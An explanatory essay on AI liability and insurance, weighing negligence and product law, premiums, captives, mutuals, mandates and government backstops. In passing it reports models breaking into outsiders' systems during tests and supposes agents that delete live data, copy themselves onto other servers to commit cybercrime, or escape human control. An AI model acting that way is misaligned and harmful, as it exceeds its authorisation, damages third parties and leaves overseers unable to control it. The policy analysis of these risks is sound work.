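### When the law makes the developer pay

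Insurance is unlikely to make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are also liable for it, according to comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). If victims can't win in court, a liability insurer has little to pay and no reason to charge more for a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, but they don't represent the institute's views.

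*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes the four main routes that US law offers victims. Several of its authors work for the insurance group Aioi Nissay Dowa.

- **Negligence:** the victim has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care.
- **Product liability:** a commercial seller pays for injuries from a defective product.
- **Abnormally dangerous activities:** a company that does something unusually risky, such as blasting, pays for the harm even if it was careful.
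- **Employer's liability:** an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Courts could extend this rule to agents that act for a developer or a user.

Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a company that lost a day's sales because of an agent might recover nothing. Trout notes that courts also tend to judge care by industry practice. If every developer tests its models for two weeks, a victim may struggle to prove that two weeks was careless, even if four weeks would have prevented the accident.

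Product liability avoids some of these problems, but US courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app. That early trial court ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Customers may also have signed away their claims, because software companies sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability in their terms of service. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still generally accept them for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A disclaimer can't bind someone who never agreed to it, so a company whose servers an agent broke into may have a better claim than the developer's own customer.

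Weil and colleagues expect liability for a model's own failures to fall mostly on developers and providers. The largest uncertainty is whether a developer must also pay when someone deliberately uses its model to cause harm, since that person is liable but often can't pay. Suppose the $1 trillion disaster would come from misuse and courts would hold the developer liable in one case out of four. The developer's expected cost would then fall from $100 million to $25 million, although the model would be just as dangerous.

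European law is becoming clearer for consumers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too hard to prove, a court can presume it. Developers can't exclude this liability in their contracts.

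However, the directive protects individuals, and covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Businesses can't use it to recover their own losses, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS or Hugging Face. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

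California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm, and a year later he signed the state's incident reporting law instead. The law's $1 million cap on penalties applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but the penalty adds little deterrence, because the developer in the example would earn $1 million in less than two hours of the month it gained by not waiting.

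### The cover developers can buy

A developer may already have some cover under ordinary policies. Trout lists professional liability insurance for technology companies, general liability insurance and, less often, cyber insurance. In 2025 brokers generally expected these policies, together with the insurance of the businesses harmed, to pay for most of the AI losses seen by then. The exclusions insurers have added since January 2026 make that less certain.

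Existing policies also leave out many of the worst losses. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a model shut down power grids, the last exclusion would apply and the insurer would pay nothing, so the premium would be the same whether the chance of that disaster was 0.1% or 10%.

Insurers told Trout they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Technology companies' professional liability cover usually costs 0.3% to 3%, and typical cyber cover costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects few insurers, if any, to offer much more than $500 million. These figures come from conversations, so signed policies could cost more or less.

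Even at a premium rate of 10%, $500 million of cover would cost $50 million a year. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, according to Trout, so the premium would have equaled about a day and a half of revenue. It could still lead OpenAI to fix a problem if doing so cost less than the premium, but it would rarely justify delaying a major model by a month.

The largest developers don't need an outside insurer. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. If Microsoft paid $50 million to its captive and had no claims, the money would stay in the group. The captive would have little reason to charge more for a model that Microsoft wanted to release, whereas an outside insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk.

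Smaller developers are more likely to want outside cover because one lawsuit could ruin them, but $50 million might be too much for them to pay. Premiums could therefore discourage a small company from releasing a model while hardly affecting a larger competitor with a more capable model.

Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of what happened after Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to have insurance or similar financial guarantees. Small drillers caused less environmental damage and produced less, while most large ones were unaffected. The study is good evidence that compulsory cover can change how much a company does. It also suggests that the effect is weakest for large companies, and most of the leading AI models come from large companies.

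### Does a more dangerous model cost more to insure?

Even for a developer that buys a lot of outside cover, premiums are a reason to delay a dangerous model only if a safer one would cost less to insure. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, doubt that it would. They argue that insurers will base premiums on a company's size and industry, which they say is how most cyber insurers set prices. Such pricing can keep an insurer solvent, but a developer couldn't lower its premium by doing safety work.

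Up-to-date claims data is scarce, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that most insurers also lack the staff to judge a model's safety. Insurers could hire outside experts, but clients and brokers prefer light checks.

The history of cyber insurance partly supports their argument. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, because officials expected insurers to spread good security practices. Instead, insurers failed to foresee the ransomware surge, then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. By 2022 the government had decided to collect incident data itself, and President Biden signed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks.

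Schwarcz and Wolff also expect AI insurers to help clients limit their liability without reducing the danger. Cyber insurers often bring in lawyers soon after an attack, partly to keep the investigation's findings out of later lawsuits. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer to record less about what its safety tests found. That would make claims against the developer harder to prove, so its premium could fall without the model becoming any safer.

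The comparison with cyber insurance is less convincing for the largest developers. An insurer that collects $15,000 from a small company can't afford to inspect its systems closely, but one that collects $20 million from a developer could spend $1 million on testing and still have 95% of the premium left. Trout reports that, according to people in the industry, insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. There are also only a few leading developers, so an insurer could study each in detail.

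More attention wouldn't necessarily produce a good estimate of a rare disaster, though. Trout found that insurers priced other catastrophic risks fairly well when they knew what might go wrong but not how often, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly when they hadn't recognized the danger, as with terrorism before September 11, 2001, and long business closures before COVID-19. A new model could pose either kind of risk. An insurer can test whether the model helps people break into computers, for example, but may not think to test for an ability that nobody has noticed.

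Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may manage risks that produce many observable accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which fits Trout's findings on known risks. They and Trout disagree mainly about rare disasters, for which neither side has direct evidence from AI. Trout relies partly on studies of pollution insurance, which seems to reduce harm from severe accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but sometimes increases smaller and more frequent pollution. Those studies support his view that insurers work harder to prevent severe losses. But insurers can inspect a fuel tank with well-established methods, while AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to inspect a model.

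### Whether a crude price would still help

A premium that doesn't vary with a developer's safety could still reduce how much the developer does. Trout treats this as the easier effect to achieve. He focuses on how carefully companies act because insurers find that harder to judge, and says an effect on the amount of activity often follows.

Premiums based on revenue seem to do little to restrain model releases. Suppose an insurer charges a developer 0.4% of its revenue. A release that brings in $1 billion adds $4 million to the premium, however the model did in its safety tests. The developer might cancel a barely profitable release because of the premium, but the premium gives it no reason to delay a dangerous model that earns as much as a safe one. If the safe model sold better, it would add more to the premium than the dangerous one.

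A higher rate would reduce activity more. At a rate of 20% of revenue, the same release would add $200 million to the premium, and the developer might drop several weaker products. But the developer would still have no reason to choose the safer of two equally profitable models, and it could avoid the charge by not buying insurance.

A crude price would work better if it depended on something closely related to danger. An insurer that couldn't estimate the chance of a disaster might still charge more for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but it would need test results before the release.

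### Pricing a model before release

Insurers usually set the premium once a year, while developers can release several models in that time. Suppose a developer renews its policy on January 1 and releases a riskier model on March 1. The insurer adds $20 million to the next year's premium. By the time the developer pays the increase, it has earned $4 billion from the model, at $400 million a month. The developer could have expected the increase, but it was too small to justify delaying the release.

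The insurer could instead cover only declared models and require a month of testing before it adds a new one. The developer would then choose between waiting and releasing without cover. With a $500 million limit and an annual premium of 10% of that limit, a month of cover costs about $4 million. A developer that would lose $400 million by waiting would probably go without cover for the month, unless a customer or lender required cover.

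Some losses happen before any release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outsiders' systems during tests, and an insurer that assessed models only at release could not have prevented those break-ins. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. An insurer concerned about such cases would have to set conditions for testing and internal use. Otherwise, a developer that delayed a release to save on its premium could still run the model internally for months.

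### Overconfidence and racing

Trout argues more broadly that insurers could correct mistakes and pressures, such as overconfidence, that affect developers but not insurers. Suppose the developer in the earlier example believes its chance of causing the disaster is 0.01%, when it is really 0.1%. It would expect to save $5 million by halving that chance, when the true figure is $50 million. An insurer with a more accurate estimate could charge a premium that revealed the mistake.

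Instead, the developer would probably think the policy was overpriced. It would value $5 billion of cover at $500,000, while the insurer would need to charge at least $5 million just to meet its expected loss. Trout accepts that overconfident companies buy too little insurance, which is one reason he thinks governments would have to require it.

When several developers have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first, even if the developers' estimates are right on average. An insurer that dealt with all of them could compare their estimates and question the lowest, so it would be more likely to notice the error than an insurer that dealt with only one.

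Developers also race one another, and Trout thinks this leads them to neglect rare disasters. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is evidence of competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that an insurer could reduce that pressure.

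If only one developer has to wait, its competitors can take its customers. Suppose they would get $300 million of the $400 million it loses in a month. If an insurer made every developer wait under the same conditions, the month would cost each only about $100 million. With $5 billion of cover and a rate that fell from 4% to 2%, each would save $150 million by waiting, making the delay worthwhile. But a developer outside the arrangement could gain a lot by releasing early, and it would gain more as more developers waited.

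Even accurate premiums wouldn't lead developers to fund enough safety research. If one developer discovers a better way to control agents, its competitors can often use the method without sharing the cost. A developer that could save $20 million on its premium with a $50 million research project might not start it, even if the project would also save its competitors $20 million each. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, liability alone can't solve this problem, because it holds companies responsible for harming others but doesn't reward them for research that benefits others.

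### How judgment-proof are the developers?

Trout had expected judgment-proofness (developers lacking the assets to pay damages) to be the main problem, but concluded that it wasn't. He thought a $20 billion liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that it could bankrupt several smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because investors might provide the money or might refuse after a disaster. His figures date from 2025, and both companies have grown considerably since.

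A developer passes Trout's test if it could pay about as much as insurers could cover, even if that is less than the largest harm its model might cause. A company with $500 billion to lose would pass easily and still face only half the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. Judgment-proofness therefore remains a serious problem for the disasters Trout most wants insurance to prevent.

He also doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, a $20 million premium is unlikely to change their behavior either. An insurer could still influence the companies by requiring better tests or refusing to cover a particular model, but only if they needed the insurance.

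Courts could discourage developers from risking the largest harms by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents. Weil and colleagues propose wider use of punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for risks too large to insure. Suppose the same carelessness creates a 0.1% chance of the $1 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of a minor accident that reveals the carelessness. If courts added $10 billion in damages after the minor accident, the developer would face an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. Because the developer could pay $10 billion, its limited wealth wouldn't weaken its incentive to be careful.

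A court would need good evidence that the minor accident could have become a disaster, and the $10 billion figure would depend on a very uncertain probability. Most of the deterrent would also come from the lawsuit rather than a premium. Several US states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself.

### When insurers refuse

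Some people expect insurers to restrain AI more by refusing to cover models than by any premium they charge. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, claims that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies.

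Premiums restrain releases where someone requires developers to carry insurance, as the financiers who lease aircraft require airlines to do. If no law, customer or lender requires a developer to insure its models, it can release them without cover.

Trout says that general liability and cyber policies are already practically a condition of selling to large companies. But if a contract requires only general liability insurance, a developer may be able to satisfy it with a policy that excludes AI. If large customers began to require cover that named the model, a developer could lose sales when insurers refused to provide it. Such a requirement would work best for products sold to businesses, and would do little to stop a developer from testing a dangerous model internally or giving one away for download.

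An insurer's refusal to cover a wealthy developer can make the developer more careful, because it has to pay for all the harm itself. If the developer already lacks the assets to pay damages, refusal adds little incentive for care and leaves victims with less money.

Governments can stop a release whether or not the developer has insurance, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily. An insurer could have stopped covering the model, but Anthropic could have kept selling it unless a rule required cover.

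## Mutuals, mandates and state guarantees for losses insurers refuse

When insurers exclude a loss or it exceeds their limits, the uninsured cost may fall on the company that deployed the agent, an outsider the agent harmed, the developer's shareholders or the taxpayer. Several proposals would change who pays, for example by having developers insure one another or the government guarantee the largest losses. These changes prevent losses only if they put more of the cost on someone who can reduce the danger.

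### Who pays for a $10 billion failure

Suppose a developer releases a faulty update to its model, and over one weekend agents at 10,000 companies delete live data. Those companies lose $7 billion, and their customers and suppliers lose another $3 billion. Assume that:

- The deployers' own insurance pays $1 billion, because many of them have low limits.
- The developer's contract caps each deployer's claim at $20,000, or $200 million in total.
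- The outsiders' own insurance pays $400 million. Outsiders never agreed to the developer's contract, and courts order the developer to pay them $1.6 billion. They recover nothing for the remaining $1 billion, which is purely financial loss.
- The developer has $500 million of liability insurance.
- The government gives $1 billion in emergency aid to hospitals and other essential deployers.

The developer owes $1.8 billion. Its insurer pays $500 million of this, and its shareholders bear the remaining $1.3 billion. The table compares this result with two alternatives. In one, the deployers' and outsiders' insurers exclude widespread failures. In the other, the developer has to pay for all the damage.

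| Who pays (in billions) | As assumed | Insurers exclude widespread failures | Developer liable for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | $4.8 | $5.8 | $0 |
| Outsiders | $1.0 | $1.4 | $0 |
| Insurers | $1.9 | $0.5 | $0.5 |
| Developer's shareholders | $1.3 | $1.3 | $9.5 |
| Taxpayers | $1.0 | $1.0 | $0 |

Insurers pay 19% of the loss in the first column, which is probably too high. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars, but Trout puts insured losses at only $400 million to $1.5 billion.

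The last column assumes that the developer can pay $9.5 billion. If its shareholders had only $4 billion to lose, the remaining $5.5 billion would fall back on the victims or the taxpayer. The result would also change if a criminal had used the model to delete the data, because the outsiders might then lose their $1.6 billion claim against the developer.

Suppose another week of testing would cost the developer $30 million and reduce the yearly chance of this failure from 1% to 0.5%. The test would prevent $50 million of expected losses. Under the original assumptions, it would save the developer's shareholders only $6.5 million in expected liability, plus at most $2.5 million in premiums, so the developer skips it. The deployers' and outsiders' insurers pay $1.4 billion, which helps the victims recover but doesn't affect this decision, because the developer doesn't pay those premiums.

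A developer that was liable for all losses, and able to pay them, would run the test because doing so would save it the full $50 million. If it insured the whole $10 billion at a premium that ignored testing, the test would save it nothing and it would skip the test again. It would have a reason to test only if the insurer cut the premium by more than $30 million in return.

Making the developer pay for everything would also give deployers that expect full compensation less reason to keep backups their agents can't reach. In the first column, each deployer bears about $480,000 on average, which is a good reason to keep such backups.

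### How much could private insurers cover?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or a loss of human control over an AI system. The $50 billion figure appears to be a judgment rather than a calculation. They place the CrowdStrike failure below that threshold, and both the September 11, 2001 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic above it. The attacks cost the US about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the pandemic cost it about $20 trillion.

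The September 11 attacks suggest that the limit of private insurance depends more on what insurers are willing to cover than on what they can pay. According to Trout, insurers paid $32.5 billion for the attacks, or about $60 billion in 2026 dollars. They had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and they quickly excluded it afterwards. US property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of capital in 2023, but that capital also backs their cover for storms, fires and car accidents.

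The $50 billion line is also a poor guide to how much cover exists below it. Insurers leave more than 80% of the loss from the $10 billion failure to others.

Some losses that insurers refuse don't call for a new institution. Leung and colleagues describe three kinds of loss outside conventional private insurance. The first comes from agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages to the outside world. Attackers can exploit this combination so reliably that the company should fix the system before anyone insures it. The second comes from companies that deliberately mislead people about their AI, and insurers have long excluded deliberate wrongdoing. Only the third, the failure of a model that many companies share, is a new problem for insurers, because it breaks the assumption that policyholders' losses are independent.

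Leung and colleagues suggest asking which obstacle to insurance each proposed remedy removes. For a shared model failure, the main obstacles are linked losses, a very large maximum loss and an unknown probability. Most proposals provide more money to cover the large loss, but fewer help estimate or reduce its probability.

### A mutual owned by the developers

The leading AI developers could set up a mutual, a nonprofit insurer they would own jointly. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss for which the law holds them fully liable. If each puts $2 billion into the mutual, it has $10 billion, enough to cover one loss. The chance of at least one loss in a given year is about 5%, but the chance of two or more is only about 0.1%, so the mutual can nearly always cover the year's losses. Without it, each developer would need $10 billion of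 its own.

The member that causes a loss pays only $2 billion of it, so joining the mutual weakens its reason to be careful. The other four members pay the remaining $8 billion, so they have a strong reason to check its work. The mutual would reduce harm only if that checking prevented more harm than the weaker incentive caused.

US nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators realized they faced large uninsured losses of their own. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits operators, organizes peer inspections and pools incident reports. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gives discounts for good results, and nuclear insurers' premiums can differ by about 40%. Trout and colleagues say that serious incidents such as partial core melts have since declined sharply. A government regulator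 also oversaw the operators throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the mutual.

Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. A mutual's members know more about the danger than an outside insurer does, and they share the savings when losses fall. In nuclear power, companies also lend engineers to the bodies that inspect their competitors. AI developers could do the same, which would help ease insurers' shortage of safety expertise.

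AI developers may not want a competitor's engineers to see an unreleased model. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate areas, so they have less to lose by sharing what they know. A mutual run by the largest developers could also use its conditions to keep a new competitor out. If several members' models share a flaw, their losses won't be independent and $10 billion could be far too little.

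Trout points out that a mutual covering the whole industry could save money by keeping safety standards low, because courts tend to judge care by industry practice. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, because the mutual could then save money only by preventing harm.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond pay for the losses it covers. They deposit the full amount of cover in advance, so the policyholder doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay years later. The bond also brings in money from outside the insurance industry, which helps when the maximum loss is large.

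Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, because $10 billion of cover requires $10 billion in deposits. At the prices investors charged for the first cyber bonds, that cover would cost roughly $1 billion a year. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Investors usually like these bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. But a disaster that frightened people away from AI could cause losses on investors' shares and bonds at the same time. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the US stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Investors might therefore ask for an even higher return on bonds that cover AI disasters.

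Some researchers hope that bond prices would show how dangerous investors think a model is. A developer would then have a reason to make its model safer if doing so lowered the price. But the developer knows far more about the model than investors do, so someone still has to inspect the model before the price can reflect its safety. Bondholders also can't require the developer to run another test.

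### Two kinds of compulsory cover

A government could require developers to buy insurance. Weil and colleagues think the case for this is much stronger for AI agents than for self-driving cars, because agent developers' liabilities are likely to vary much more widely. Trout also supports a mandate but argues that its design matters a great deal, and he compares two versions.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
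|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
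| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captive owned by the developer it insures |

Trout expects the broad version to do little for safety. Insurers would compete for a large number of new customers by charging low prices, and would learn about the risk only as claims came in. With cover spread across so many policyholders, they would put little effort into preventing losses at any one of them. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through their captive insurers. Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if allowed to.

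The broad version would push insurers to state clearly whether they cover AI, and it could help people harmed by a small company that couldn't otherwise pay. Trout gives these benefits less weight because he is looking for ways to reduce harm. He thinks developers already have good reasons to prevent ordinary accidents, since customers can leave a company whose product keeps failing.

He prefers the narrow version because it would force someone to study the rare disasters that developers are most likely to neglect. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few clients would have to assess the risks before any claims came in. The government would have to specify the disasters, and Trout points out that state legislators have begun to define them. New York's AI safety bill, for example, has a category called "critical harms".

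The main difficulty is finding an insurer, since Trout expects the ordinary market to offer little coverage above $500 million. Insurers quoted him rates of 6% to 10% for smaller amounts. At those rates, $2 billion of coverage would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If nobody sold it, the mandate would effectively ban advanced AI development, which Trout doesn't want.

Trout proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual, and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market won't, and regulators can compel them to take part. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual would, since a mutual returns its surplus to its members, and to invest less in safety, though still more than any other kind of insurer.

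His work for AIUC doesn't obviously explain this preference, since the broad mandate would probably bring AIUC more customers.

In the $10 billion failure, the narrow mandate's $2 billion policy would pay all of the $1.8 billion the developer owes. That would move $1.3 billion of the loss from the shareholders to the insurer, but the deployers and outsiders would receive nothing extra. The developer would also have less reason to test the update, unless the insurer charged less when it did. The mandate would help the victims only if the law also made the developer liable for more of their losses, or if the developer would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

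The narrow mandate would also miss foreign developers and those just behind the leaders. A company might release a model for download while it is insured and then go out of business, and people could keep running the model for years with no insurer covering the losses it causes.

Critics worry that insurers would use a mandate to lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout cites a study of the US liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of such influence. He gives more weight to the concern that private inspection could replace public regulation. The two have sometimes worked together, as when US car insurers lobbied the government to require airbags.

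### Making competitors pay

If a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, the law could require its competitors to pay the victims what it still owed. If the developer in the example were liable for the full $10 billion and could pay only $4.5 billion, including insurance, four competitors would each pay about $1.4 billion.

This arrangement compensates the victims without making the failed developer less careful, since its shareholders have already lost everything. It also gives the competitors a reason to watch one another before anything goes wrong. Trout and colleagues argue that developers already share some of the harm from a disaster, because a major accident at one would damage the reputations of them all.

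But competitors can prevent the disaster only if they have the power to inspect one another's models or demand changes. Without that power, a careful developer faces a large bill for someone else's mistake. The shared bill could also bankrupt a smaller competitor, leaving the rest to pay even more.

US oil companies pay into a national fund for oil spills through a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout considers funds of this kind the worst form of insurance for moral hazard. A charge on AI developers' revenue would have the same fault.

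### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after a near miss, which would make the developer's shareholders pay while the company is still solvent. Weil and colleagues expect that insurers covering such awards would have to invest in estimating how likely agents are to cause a catastrophe. In states that don't allow this insurance, the developer would have to make the estimate itself.

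The proposal is meant to prevent disasters and would do little for their victims. Punitive damages normally go to whoever brings the lawsuit, so none of the money would be held in reserve for a later disaster. The proposal also wouldn't work for a disaster that came without a warning. A developer that expected a $10 billion penalty for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide the incident.

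Scholars disagree about whether punitive damages should grow or shrink. Trout and colleagues note that limiting them would make liability easier to insure, because the insurer could better predict its largest loss. Weil accepts less predictable awards in return for more deterrence.

### The nuclear layers

For the largest losses, the remaining option is a government backstop, a promise to pay the part of a loss above a set amount. The US created one for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, because electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance and insurers wouldn't cover a major accident. The act made insurance compulsory and directed all legal claims to the plant operator, even if a supplier had contributed to the accident. An insurer could then cover one company per plant without having to guess whom the victims would sue.

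Trout and colleagues describe three layers of payment for a nuclear accident. Insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything above that. A $10 billion accident would cost insurers $500 million, the industry $9.5 billion and the government nothing. In a $50 billion accident, the government's share would be about $36.5 billion.

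American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the first layer. Its engineers inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the engineers' ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is usually private. This suggests that the surcharges reflect real differences in safety. Because the pool is the only seller of this compulsory cover, it can recover a large loss from many years of later premiums.

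The backstop brought private insurers into the market, and they have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. But adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover is not much higher than it was in 1957.

Fewer payers would share the second layer for AI. The US has more than 90 power reactors, so $13 billion comes to about $140 million per reactor. Five AI developers splitting the same sum would have to pay $2.6 billion each. The wealthiest could afford that, but it could ruin a smaller one. However, an insurer could study five developers much more closely than hundreds.

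AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from the results takes about 8 months, compared with about 50 years for a nuclear plant. Insurers would learn from mistakes sooner but have less time to study each model.

Finally, a reactor stays in one place, so an inspector can visit it and everyone knows which operator is responsible if it leaks. A model can run in thousands of data centers and, if its developer has released it for download, on computers the developer doesn't know about. Directing all claims to one company wouldn't help if an agent had copied itself so many times that nobody could tell which company was responsible.

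### Terrorism insurance after 2001

When insurers suddenly left the terrorism insurance market after the September 11 attacks, many borrowers could no longer buy the cover their bank loans required, which stopped large construction projects and grounded airlines. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, but Trout and colleagues put the general rise in property insurance premiums at only about 5%.

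It is unclear how much of the economic harm came from the loss of insurance. Deaths and destroyed property account for $56 billion of the $150 billion total. Trout and colleagues cite research attributing most of the total to consumers' fear, and say only that the insurers' retreat made the harm worse.

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government pays most of their losses above a deductible after a very large attack. Insurers returned to the market and began to use models of terrorism risk. Underwriters have little confidence in these models but consider them better than nothing.

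Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can recover some of its payments later through surcharges on policyholders. An insurer that doesn't pay for the government's share has less reason to charge more for a vulnerable building or to avoid insuring too many buildings in one district. The owner then has less reason to add barriers or guards.

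A free government guarantee would probably do more damage in AI than in terrorism insurance. A building owner can make an attack less destructive but has little influence over whether terrorists plan one, whereas an AI developer designs the system that might cause the disaster and decides when to release it. If the government paid for the worst outcomes without charging the developer, the company best able to prevent them would have less reason to do so.

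Insurers would also find it harder to limit their exposure. An insurer worried about terrorism can refuse to cover more buildings in lower Manhattan, but it often can't tell which clients depend on a particular AI model.

Refusing to promise help doesn't fully solve the problem, because, as Trout and colleagues argue, nobody would believe a government that said it would never rescue essential industries after a disaster. Developers and deployers may therefore already count on some public help without paying for it. An explicit backstop would at least let the government ask for something in return, such as better security, access for inspectors or a premium. The government could also share summaries of its classified tests of AI models with insurers, who couldn't run those tests themselves.

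Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium for disasters that private insurers won't cover and spend the money on safety. The developer in the earlier example could halve a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster by waiting, which would cost it $400 million in profit. Private insurance gave it almost no reason to wait. Although the developer could never pay for the disaster, it could pay a government premium equal to the expected loss. Waiting would cut that premium from $1 billion to $500 million, leaving the developer $100 million better off after the lost profit.

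The result depends on the government's estimate of the risk. If officials halved their estimates of both probabilities, waiting would save only $250 million and the developer would release the model at once. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might eventually help set the price, but he says they need considerable work first.
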